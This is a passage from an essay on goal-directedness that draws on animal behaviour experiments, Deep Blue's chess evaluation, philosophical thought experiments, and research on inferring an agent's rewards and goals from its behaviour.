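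But they did not rely entirely on outward behaviour. They pointed out that someone who decides to drink chooses a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions, and called this purpose "a physiological fact". If the purpose exists before the hand moves, it is something inside the person. They also counted a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful, although it is too fast for signals from the fly to correct it. Whatever aims the strike must therefore already be in the frog when it starts.

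Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed the behavioural account further. Nagel called the ability to reach an endpoint by several routes "plasticity" and the ability to get back on course "persistence". He excluded marbles by adding Sommerhoff's condition of "orthogonality", which requires that the disturbance and the correction could in principle vary independently. For example, the kidneys could work fast or slowly whatever the amount of water in the blood, and their rate matches that amount only because of how the body is organised.

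### The marble, the salmon and the tadpole

A marble in a bowl has both plasticity and persistence. But the force that brings it back to the bottom depends directly on how far up the side it is, so the disturbance and the correction can't vary independently. Requiring them to be independent correctly excludes the marble from goal-directed systems, but it is hard to see any other reason to adopt this condition.

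Ernst Mayr's requirement of an evolved program excludes the marble more simply, because a marble has no program. For Mayr, the program starts the process, and feedback only makes it more precise. He called a program "closed" if the genes fix its instructions and "open" if learning can add to them, and he thought that most complex animal behaviour came from open programs.

Nagel objected that evolution also programmed the knee reflex, which doesn't seem to have a goal. He added that because nobody can observe the program, people must recognise goal-directed processes in some other way. Okasha answers that how people recognise something is separate from what makes it what it is. People recognised gold by its colour for thousands of years before anyone knew about its atoms. Okasha still rejects Mayr's program, because genes respond constantly to conditions inside and outside the body, so the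 genome is at best metaphorically a program that starts and directs a process.

Okasha thinks an inner representation could serve the same function. In the simplest case, a system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with the present situation, and acts to reduce the difference. The representation needn't be conscious, since cognitive scientists find that parts of the brain represent many things the person is unaware of.

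A salmon whose home stream has dried up still migrates, though there is no stream to provide feedback or serve as an endpoint. If a goal is defined as the place where behaviour ends up, or as the source of the feedback, an observer can't say what the fish is looking for. This case shows why one might want a goal to be represented inside the organism.

Biologists know that young salmon learn the smell of their stream before they go to sea. In the 1970s, Arthur Hasler and colleagues exposed young coho salmon to one of two artificial chemicals and released them into Lake Michigan. About a year and a half later, the researchers added each chemical to a different stream, and most of the salmon they recovered had entered the stream with the chemical they had been exposed to. So the salmon has a memory of a smell, which lasts whether or not the stream does. This memory also explains how a salmon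 can mistakenly swim up a stream where it never lived.

The tadpole is a harder case because its development into a frog has both plasticity and persistence. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin studied tadpoles with deformed faces. They found that over the first few months, misplaced jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal positions along paths that they don't follow in healthy tadpoles. A fixed list of movements would not have produced these new paths.

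But it doesn't follow that anything in the tadpole represents a frog. Vandenberg and colleagues suggested that each structure gauges and adjusts its position relative to its neighbours, which would require no information about the whole frog. Nagel saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genes resemble a desire or a belief. Okasha notes that some philosophers think genes represent the body they help to build, but that this is more controversial than saying that brains represent the world.

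It seems better to accept that the tadpole and the salmon work differently than to stretch the idea of representation to cover the tadpole. Okasha's objections to purely behavioural definitions apply either way. People often pursue goals erratically, change their minds, or give up at the first setback, and nobody concludes that they had no goal. Like the salmon, these people have an inner state that concerns the outcome.

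### What Deep Blue had inside it

Tyler's favourite comparison was with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Tyler wrote that Deep Blue is trying to win even though none of the thousands of terms in its utility function mentions winning. We can check this against *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), which describes how the machine chose its moves.

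Like almost all chess programs of its time, Deep Blue looked ahead, scored each position it reached, and valued each move as if the opponent would choose the reply worst for Deep Blue. Suppose it is comparing two moves. After the first, the opponent can reach positions that Deep Blue scores at +2 or −1, and after the second, +0.5 or 0. The first move is therefore worth −1 and the second 0, so Deep Blue plays the second.

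If a chess computer could search to the end of every game, it would need only three scores: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. No computer can search that far. Deep Blue looked about 12 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and up to about 40 along lines where the moves were forced. When it searched from the opening position, almost all the games it reached were still unfinished, and the three scores can't distinguish between them. It therefore needed an evaluation function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is.

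Deep Blue's evaluation function first made a quick estimate, based mainly on which pieces remained and where they stood. If this estimate wasn't decisive, it also evaluated features such as trapped pieces, weak pawns and king safety. Before the king had castled, for instance, it calculated how safe the king would be on each side of the board and in the centre, and combined the three figures. The designers later counted more than 8,000 features. Nearly all of them describe pieces and squares, as Tyler's remark implies.

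But some of them do refer to winning. The evaluation function includes a table that records whether the side with the pawn wins in endings of king and pawn against king. The search also has to recognise checkmate. Tyler's statement is therefore false of the evaluation function, and even more clearly false of the whole program.

A chess program ranks a win above all the other features it evaluates. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so the program normally protects it, but it will give up the queen if its search finds that this forces checkmate. Animals have many traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, but few if any animals have an inner state for reproduction that can overrule these traits when they conflict. The male beetle stays attracted to large brown objects even when mating with them can't produce offspring.

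In another respect, Deep Blue was more like the beetle, because it could not detect when its evaluation function was producing bad moves. In its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, the score was level after four games, but Kasparov then identified its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu and colleagues made it easier to change the weight of each feature, and they adjusted these weights between games in 1997. Deep Blue had a representation of checkmate, but its designers had to correct the features that guided its play in the rest of the game, much as selection can correct an animal's instincts over generations.

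Deep Blue also shows that representing an outcome isn't enough to make it a goal. The program represented its own defeat as precisely as its victory, and both representations affected its moves. Victory was the goal because the program chose moves that led to higher scores, and a win scored highest. If an engineer had reversed the signs of the scores, the same machine would have played to lose.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

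A program can also have tendencies that nothing inside it describes. Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. None of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from how the program worked as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* discusses this as an objection to Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are like sentences in the brain, since the program seems to act on a belief that isn't represented anywhere inside it.

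Fodor's defenders answer by distinguishing data from the rules for using them. A chess program has to represent the board and the pieces, because it manipulates those representations when it considers a move, but it doesn't have to represent every rule it follows. Nor could it, since some rules have to be part of the machinery that carries out the others. Similarly, someone who knows that the shop closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday will conclude that it is closed, without having to think of the rule of logic that connects these thoughts.

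This reply defends Fodor's theory, but it leaves open whether the program really wants its queen out. We could find out by blocking the queen. Suppose the program tends to bring out its queen because it gives a high score to pieces that can reach many squares. If its own pawns block the queen and a knight can reach good squares, it will move the knight and leave the queen where it is. A program with the goal of getting its queen out early would move the pawns out of the way. So "it wants its queen out early" summarizes the program's ordinary games well, but we can't rely on it to predict moves in unusual ones.

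However, a goal can be hard to find by looking inside a machine. Some neural networks spread a piece of information over many units, so that nothing in the network looks like a statement of it, though further calculations can still recover it. This is one reason why goals inside trained AI models are harder to find than a king-and-pawn table.

Conversely, an investigator may find a representation that has little to do with what the whole system wants. When a computer multiplies two numbers, it manipulates long strings of ones and zeros, and few of the steps correspond to anything a user would call a belief about the numbers. Similarly, parts of a person's brain may represent things the person neither believes nor wants.

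### Rats, levers and pellets that made them ill

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome without examining its brain. Okasha describes two criteria proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The "goal criterion" requires that the animal's behavior depend on whether it currently wants the outcome. The "instrumental criterion" requires that the behavior also depend on whether it brings the outcome about.

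In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the first criterion by making a reward unattractive after rats had learned to work for it. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet, and on alternate days they received another kind for free. The researchers then used injections to make half the rats ill after eating the earned pellets and the other half ill after eating the free ones, until the rats refused the pellets paired with illness. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer produced any food. The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

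The final stage had to withhold the food, since otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Because no pellets appeared, the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced those pellets, and that those pellets were bad. With the free pellets, the experimenters could make both groups equally ill, so illness alone could not have made one group press less.

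Adams found in 1982 that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The lever press looks the same in both groups and began as a way of getting food, but after long training it no longer depends on the rat wanting the food.

Human infants make a similar mistake. An infant who has found a toy several times under one cover will often reach for that cover again, even after watching someone hide the toy under a different one. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant does have the goal of getting the toy, but that this goal conflicts with an established pattern of reaching. They describe a goal as a temporary attractor, a state towards which the infant's brain, body and surroundings tend. On their account, having the goal doesn't require an inner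 state that represents the toy.

The marble in the bowl also has an attractor, so Barandiaran and Rama have to exclude it by requiring that the system start, adjust and end its behaviour in relation to the goal. Their account fits the infant well, but Adams and Dickinson's rats are harder for it to explain. During the test, both groups of rats were in the same box with the same lever and no pellets, so the difference in their behaviour must have come from something in the rats that concerned the pellets they had earned earlier. This does what a representation would do, even if one avoids calling it that.

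An animal meets Dickinson's instrumental criterion only if it can learn that a different action has started to produce the reward. Dickinson argues that rats can do this. Okasha thinks the requirement is too strict, because an animal might act on its beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. He would instead count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. This criterion covers more animals, but observers can easily be wrong about which explanations are feasible.

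Some theorists would dismiss such experiments. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs or desires, so no experiment could show that rats have them. The ethologist David McFarland went further and held that even human behaviour isn't really goal-directed, and that natural selection has given people the illusion that it is. Okasha gives little weight to arguments that rule out animal goals in advance. If inner representations cause much of what people do, it would be surprising if they caused none of the behaviour of other animals with similar brains and a shared ancestry.

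### Jays, plovers and spiders

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998, Clayton and Dickinson used this habit to change the value of food without making any bird ill. They let jays hide peanuts and worms, of which the birds prefer worms. Jays that had learned that worms go bad after a few days searched for worms after 4 hours but for peanuts after 124 hours. Other jays, which had always found the worms fresh, still searched for worms after 124 hours. The researchers had removed the food before the test, so the birds could not find it by smell.

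This is good evidence that a jay remembers what it hid and changes its plan when that food loses its value. What jays do about thieves is harder to interpret. They put off hiding food while other birds are watching, and they prefer places that others can't see. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson insist that beliefs, desires and memories are needed to explain this. In 2001, Emery and Clayton found that jays that had stolen food would later move their own food if another bird had seen them hide it, but jays that had never stolen did not.

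In 2012, Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a computer model in which jays moved their food mainly because they were under stress, and it reproduced much of the observed behaviour. The model doesn't show that real jays work this way, but it does show that protecting food from thieves may require less thought than it appears to. A jay that has stolen food may therefore move its own without wanting to protect it from other thieves.

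The piping plover's broken-wing display raises the same difficulty. Carolyn Ristau thought that the bird wants to lead intruders away. She found that plovers came to react more strongly to a person who had walked up to their nest than to one who had only passed by. This shows that plovers learn which intruders are dangerous, but not that they want the intruder to go somewhere else. A simpler rule, such as "flutter where the predator can see you, away from the nest", would produce many of the same movements.

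A test like Dickinson's could help decide between these explanations. For example, an experimenter could have one intruder walk straight to the nest whenever the plover displays and leave whenever it sits still. A plover that displays in order to lead intruders away should eventually stop displaying to that person. If it kept displaying, this would suggest a fixed response, although it might also mean that plovers are slow to learn.

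The hunting spider *Portia* is a clearer case. It steers its detours by horizontal lines, which works because a spider can often walk along them. Bennett's standard requires varied behaviours that serve one goal, so a single rule like this gives no reason to say that the spider plans its route.

But the spider may still represent its prey. In 2014, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson let *Portia africana* spiders look at a dead spider for 30 seconds, lowered a shutter for 90 seconds, and then raised it to reveal either the same kind of prey or a different kind. Significantly fewer spiders attacked when the kind of prey had changed, so the spiders must have kept some record of the first prey. An animal can therefore have an inner state that stands for its prey even if it follows a simple rule to reach that prey.

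### Lookup tables and remote control

These experiments use behaviour as evidence about what is inside an animal. Dennett sometimes seems to suggest that a goal is just a pattern of behaviour, in which case there would be nothing further to find. Two thought experiments are meant to show that this view of goals is wrong.

Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, argues against defining the mind by behaviour. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test no longer than the stored conversations, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a jukebox.

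Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in 1983, in which a human body behaves exactly as a person would but has no working brain. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using an enormous list of what a typical person would do in each situation, given everything that has happened to them.

Dennett's main reply is that such tables are too big to exist. If a judge had 1,000 possible remarks to choose from each time, a table that covered ten of the judge's remarks would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries. A real machine that answered sensibly would have to use something more efficient, such as representations it can combine in new ways. So in practice we can infer from behaviour that a system isn't using a table.

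That is a good reason to trust behavioural tests, but it doesn't answer Block's question, which is whether the machine would have beliefs and goals if it did exist. The machine's size has no bearing on that. If Dennett agrees it would have none, then what happens inside a system matters. If he says it would have them, he has to accept that looking up the next line in a list can amount to wanting something.

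In Dennett's 1978 story "Where Am I?", surgeons keep the narrator's brain in a vat, from which it controls his body by radio, and it is natural to say that he still has beliefs and desires. So Peacocke's example is troubling because of the table on Mars, not because of the radio link or the distance. A defender of Dennett can also say that whatever intelligence the table has came from the people who compiled it. But this again explains the table's goals by its origin and workings, which goes beyond predicting its behaviour.

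A small internal change can distinguish a table-driven machine from a system that represents its goal. If an engineer reversed the scores in Deep Blue, it would play differently in almost every position. To make a table-driven machine play to lose, someone would have to rewrite its entries one at a time. Adams and Dickinson made a change like the one to Deep Blue, but from the outside. They made the rats want one kind of pellet less, and the rats became less willing to press a lever for it, even though the lever had played no part in making them ill.

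Block's machine never goes wrong because its lookup table has an entry for every possibility. Many animals are more like a very short table. A fig wasp, for example, has only a few responses, but laying its sons first and then its daughters works well in nearly every fig because its ancestors laid their eggs in similar figs.

### Searle's objection

Some philosophers would not count even Deep Blue's table of wins as a genuine representation. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define intentionality as "aboutness", and the philosopher John Searle distinguished things that are really about something from things that people only describe that way. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real desire for water, while "the lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn is dry. Searle called the lawn's thirst "as-if" intentionality. Words on a page are a third case, because they do mean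 something, but only because people use them to mean it.

Searle held that human mental states are intrinsically about things because they involve understanding, and that a computer can run a program without understanding anything. On this view, an entry in Deep Blue's table stands for a win only because engineers interpret it that way. *Intentionality* (1995) calls the notion of understanding behind this standard "not entirely clear". This is a serious weakness, because nobody can use the standard to decide whether a jay or a salmon has a genuine goal.

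Dennett replied in 1987 that the objection also applies to people. He imagined someone who wants to survive 400 years in hibernation and builds a robot to protect them during that time. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Searle would have to say that its goals are derived from the sleeper's. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are only derived, ours are too, because natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes.

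The comparison is less exact than Dennett needs, because the robot's builder wants to survive and the robot's goals could derive from that real goal, whereas genes and natural selection have no goals. Dennett could answer that this helps his case. If a process without goals can produce creatures that have them, there is no reason why engineers couldn't produce such machines too. That seems right, but it also means that people's goals are their own rather than inherited from selection, so reproduction isn't their goal just because selection favoured it.

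Searle's distinction makes little difference to predicting behaviour. Kasparov had to expect the same moves from Deep Blue whether or not it understood chess. But an opponent who learned that it represented checkmate would know that it might sacrifice its queen. Whether a system understands anything is therefore a separate question from how its representations affect what it does, and only the second question has testable consequences.

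### What a represented goal adds

A system that represents its goal can find new ways to achieve it. Couples who can't conceive may try fertility drugs or in vitro fertilisation, which none of their ancestors used. Nobody could predict this from a desire for sex alone. A male mouse with a vasectomy, by contrast, can go on mating for months without siring any pups. Laboratories use such males to prepare females to receive another mouse's embryos.

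It also makes behaviour change when the value of the outcome changes, as happened with the rats. A couple who decide they have enough children will start using contraception but usually keep having sex. An observer who knows they want both sex and a certain number of children can predict this. An observer who assumes their only goal is reproduction would expect them to keep having sex without contraception, and one who assumes only a sex drive could not predict when they would start using it.

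A represented goal also helps in situations nobody has met before. When doctors discovered in 1961 that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, women could avoid it during pregnancy even though it had no warning taste and had not made them ill. They needed only to know what it did and to want a healthy child. Natural selection would have taken many generations to produce an aversion to it.

These examples also show what people represent as their goal. Some couples who can't have a child with their own eggs or sperm use a donor's, and others adopt, so they seem to want a child to bring up. Few men offer to pay sperm banks to use their sperm, which suggests that very few people pursue copies of their genes with the same ingenuity.

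Tyler was right that the question makes little difference to someone who studies wasps in ordinary figs or beetles among other beetles, because there an animal that represents reproduction as a goal would behave nearly the same as one that follows a few good rules. An observer who wrongly credits the beetle with a represented goal will mispredict its behavior only in unusual surroundings, such as near a bottle left by the road.

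## Whether behaviour can show which goal a system has

Engineers could look up the scores that Deep Blue gave to wins and losses, but an observer usually has to infer an animal's goal from its behaviour. This is difficult because behaviour depends on what the animal believes as well as what it wants. A mouse that walks towards a cat may not have seen it. Mathematicians and AI researchers have studied how many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour, and how an observer might choose between them.

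### Inferring rewards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, to earn as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with the policy and tries to work out the rewards. In the simplest case, the observer knows how the agent's surroundings work, and assumes that the agent knows this too and always makes the best choice. Even then, infinitely many sets of rewards fit any policy.

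Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless reasons why behaviour may not reveal an agent's goal from the serious one. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes none of the agent's choices, so these versions differ only in their units. If an agent gets the same reward everywhere, every behaviour is optimal for it, so no experiment can rule out such a reward. The serious problem is that two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in the one environment where the agent has been observed.

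In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, that lies on some of its routes. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only 4. If the agent now goes to *y* and stays there, it must value *y*. The choice also puts a minimum on how much. If the agent values a reward 20% less for each step it has to wait, *y* must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as *x*, because *y* comes seven steps sooner.

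Amin and Singh tested this approach on a simulated agent in a grid of 100 squares, one worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. When they used a single maze, even their best estimate was wrong by more than 5 points on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged about 0.27 if an algorithm had picked the mazes to be informative, and about 0.97 if they were randomly generated. So it helps to watch an agent in more mazes, especially in ones where the remaining hypotheses predict different behaviour.

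Watching several agents pursue the same goal in different environments can also show what that goal is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which this method identifies the rewards up to a constant. It also proves that no number of agents is enough when the environment contains certain variables that their actions can't influence.

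An observer may not need to know exactly which goal a system has. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining candidates lead to the same answer to the question at hand. An observer can ignore *y* when predicting the agent's next trip through the original maze, but not when planning to move the walls.

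### Agents that may be irrational or mistaken

Animals sometimes make systematic mistakes. Adams's rats, for instance, kept pressing a lever for food that had made them ill if they had practised long enough. An observer of such an animal has to infer both its goal and its way of turning goals into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call its "planner" in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

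Behaviour alone puts no limit on what a system's goal could be. Any goal can produce the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns a goal into actions. Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese. It might want nothing and have a planner that produces these movements regardless. It might want, at each moment, to make exactly the movement it makes. It might also hate each of these movements and have a planner that always picks whatever it hates most. Moving the walls of the maze doesn't help an observer choose between these explanations, because each can account for the mouse's behaviour in every maze.

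The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these strange stories are among the simplest. Any combination of goal and planner has to contain enough information to reproduce the mouse's behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else. A sensible account, in which the mouse wants food but is forgetful, is longer because it has to describe the hunger and the forgetfulness separately. For every sensible account there is also one of about the same length with the opposite goal. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language for measuring length, which nobody has managed to define exactly.)

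If engineers had reversed the signs of Deep Blue's scores, it would have played to lose. If they had also made it choose the lowest score instead of the highest, it would have played exactly as before. An observer therefore can't tell from its moves alone whether the program has the goal of winning and pursues it well, or has the goal of losing and pursues it badly. The difference would matter to anyone who tried to correct the program's judgement, because a program with the goal of losing would then start to lose.

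Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner that behaviour can't supply. People routinely make such assumptions about each other, and mostly agree. Biologists have an extra reason for theirs, since natural selection tends to remove animals that reliably choose what harms them. This makes the cheese-hating mouse very unlikely. But selection only supports the assumption that animals are good at doing what it favoured. To conclude that reproduction is their goal, biologists must also assume that animals want what selection favoured, which is the claim in dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann object similarly to treating human biases as rational choices for an ancestral environment. They say this assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

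Even when an observer knows an agent's goal and the agent pursues it without mistakes, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do without knowing its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps all of these patients, and B helps half of them. Each treatment also helps a third of the other patients. The AI has learned all this correctly. It then has to treat patients who are all taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure.

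The AI could choose either treatment, even though A looks like the obvious choice, because the patients whose blood pressure used to be poor may differ from the rest in other ways. The AI might believe that, once these patients take the second drug, none of them will respond to A and all of them will respond to B, so that A would help only 40% of all patients and B would help 80%. Or it might believe that A would help 80% and B only 20%. Both beliefs are consistent with everything the AI has seen, so an observer who knows its goal and its whole record still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

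The ambiguity shrinks when the new situation resembles the old one. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure from the start, A would help at least 90% of patients in the new situation and B at most 55%, so the AI would have to choose A whatever it believed about the other 10%. Researchers who can examine an agent's internal workings can also judge its choices by what it believes, rather than by the facts alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explores this approach.

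### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let a theorist choose a system's goal and beliefs together. The theorist is assumed to know the system's policy, meaning how it would respond to any series of inputs, which is far more than anyone knows about an animal. The theorist then makes up an environment that reacts to the system's actions and sometimes registers a success. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, and need not resemble the real ones, while the success represents its supposed goal. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success in that environment.

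McGregor and colleagues prove that every system, not just special ones such as animals and chess programs, is optimal for some goal and environment. If the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same history in the same way, its behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and environment.

The construction behind this result is trivial. For a clock that ticks once a second, a theorist can invent an environment in which each tick on time has a one-half chance of bringing success, and the first missed tick ends all further chances. A clock that never misses a tick will eventually succeed. One that stops after ten ticks has a 1 − (½)¹⁰ chance, or about 99.9%, so stopping even that late makes it less likely to succeed. The clock therefore behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it must keep ticking to succeed.

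McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal among the policies open to an agent with limited memory. In the puzzle, a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look identical and the driver can't remember passing the first. Always turning fails, and so does always going straight. Tossing a coin at each junction works a quarter of the time, which is the best that a driver without memory can do. When memory isn't limited, random behaviour can't be the only optimal policy. If turning left half the time and right half the time gives the best possible chance of success, then always turning left must give the same chance.

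Requiring the system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new information doesn't exclude the contrived attributions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by the same three researchers, proves that an attribution that is permissible now remains permissible later, provided that the theorist updates the supposed beliefs by Bayes' rule and assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet. The clock's supposed belief that it must keep ticking therefore passes this test, just as a belief about cheese does.

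McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which attributions are "better", more natural or more useful for a given system. They suspect that "it believes it must do exactly what it does" will rarely be a good explanation of a real agent's behaviour. They think the way to identify better attributions may involve the limits on what real agents can compute.

These results undermine one way of defending Tyler's claim. A celibate monk's behaviour is consistent with the goal of reproducing if he has suitable beliefs, but with other beliefs it is also consistent with the goal of never reproducing. Even the clock's behaviour is consistent with a goal. Consistency with a goal is therefore no evidence that a system has it. The goal has to account for the behaviour better than some alternative does, and researchers have proposed two main ways of making this comparison.

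### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" reacts to its inputs according to a table, and an "agent" does whatever best achieves some goal, apart from occasional random errors. If the observer considers both kinds equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

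Here P(behaviour | agent) is an average over all the goals the observer considers, and P(behaviour | device) over all the tables. Averaging penalises a kind of description that could have fitted almost any behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each device description was a table that set the next move according to the type of square in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. With six types of square and four directions, a table covers 24 situations. Each situation has four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. They made the triangle follow various paths and calculated how well each kind of description accounted for them. The scores below are minus the natural logarithm of the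 path's probability under each kind of description. Lower scores are better, and a score 2.3 lower means that the description makes the path ten times as probable.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning on meeting a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
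| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route to a balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy route favours it even more strongly, because the balloon was hard to reach and a system that only reacted to nearby squares would have been unlikely to get there. For the path that changed direction, the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without this, the agent description would have scored 92.1 and the device description would have scored better.

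The calculation compares only these two descriptions, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle on the random path is a device, even though neither description fits that path well.

Orseau and colleagues also picked the four goals by hand, which makes the experiments less convincing. If they had added the goal of running round the same circuit, the first path would have looked much more like the work of an agent. They could not have included every goal, because any path perfectly fits the goal of making exactly the moves in that path. Their general theory deals with this by giving complicated goals less weight, which was unnecessary with only four balloons. Treating errors as random is another simplification. A weak chess player who loses to a grandmaster is still trying to win, and the player's bad moves are not random.

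An observer can therefore use the method to test whether a given list of goals describes some behaviour better than a given set of reactions. A biologist could usefully apply it to fig wasps, comparing the hypothesis that a wasp maximises its number of grandchildren with the hypothesis that it lays ten sons and then only daughters, to see which makes the observed broods more probable. The comparison would not test any rule the biologist had not thought of.

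### Improvement over chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of ½, and the natural logarithm of ½ is −0.69.

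Someone who thinks that the mouse wants cheese needs to allow for its mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues do this by assuming as little as possible about the mouse beyond its level of success. The probability of each move is then proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the value of the result and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it. Let *u* be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The value of β that best fits this mouse is the logarithm of 2, which makes the two moves proportional to 2 and ½ and so gives the right move a probability of 2/2.5, or 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is

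0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The mouse's score is the improvement over guessing, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. This means that, on average, the assumed goal makes each of the mouse's moves about 1.2 times as probable as guessing does, which compounds to a factor of about 7 over ten moves. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would score 0.

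A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour would be just as easy to predict from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases. Without that change, the score measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the outcome but doesn't distinguish seeking it from avoiding it.

When the observer doesn't know the goal, the method tries every way of valuing a chosen set of outcomes and keeps the highest score. If that set includes the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the clock can have the goal of ticking. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave out the actions and consider only their effects.

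They also found that easy goals provide less evidence. In a simulated grid with a cliff, they widened the target from one square to as many as four and measured how well the goal of reaching it explained an optimal policy. The score fell as the target grew, because more policies would reach a large target by accident. But when they used the method to infer the goal instead of specifying it, the score stayed high. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the target, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares described it better.

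One of their theorems applies to reproduction. Suppose that an animal's choices affect its number of offspring only through certain intermediate outcomes, such as what it eats, where it shelters and which mates it finds. The theorem implies that its choices must then look at least as strongly directed towards those outcomes as towards offspring. By this measure, no observation of such an animal could favour offspring as its goal over the whole set of intermediate outcomes. However, the theorem allows the animal to value those outcomes in any combination, however complicated. A single drive such as hunger may still predict the animal's choices much less well than the goal of having offspring does, and that goal may be far quicker to state than the right combination of drives.

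The score also depends on where the observer watched the system. A proposed goal may predict behaviour well in familiar surroundings because it coincides with the real goal there, but predict it poorly elsewhere. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, since the observer may have measured the wrong outcomes.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a third measure. It is how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a random goal and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. In small simulated environments, policies with high scores tended to keep more later states within reach and stay in place less often. This could be a sign that a system is pursuing some goal, but it doesn't identify the goal.

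### How finely to describe a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases in which every choice leads to the same result. If there is no cheese in a grid, a mouse looking for cheese can do no better than one wandering at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its movements can't show whether it wanted to be swallowed. These objections are weaker than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest, because MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of evidence. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so one would expect a score of zero.

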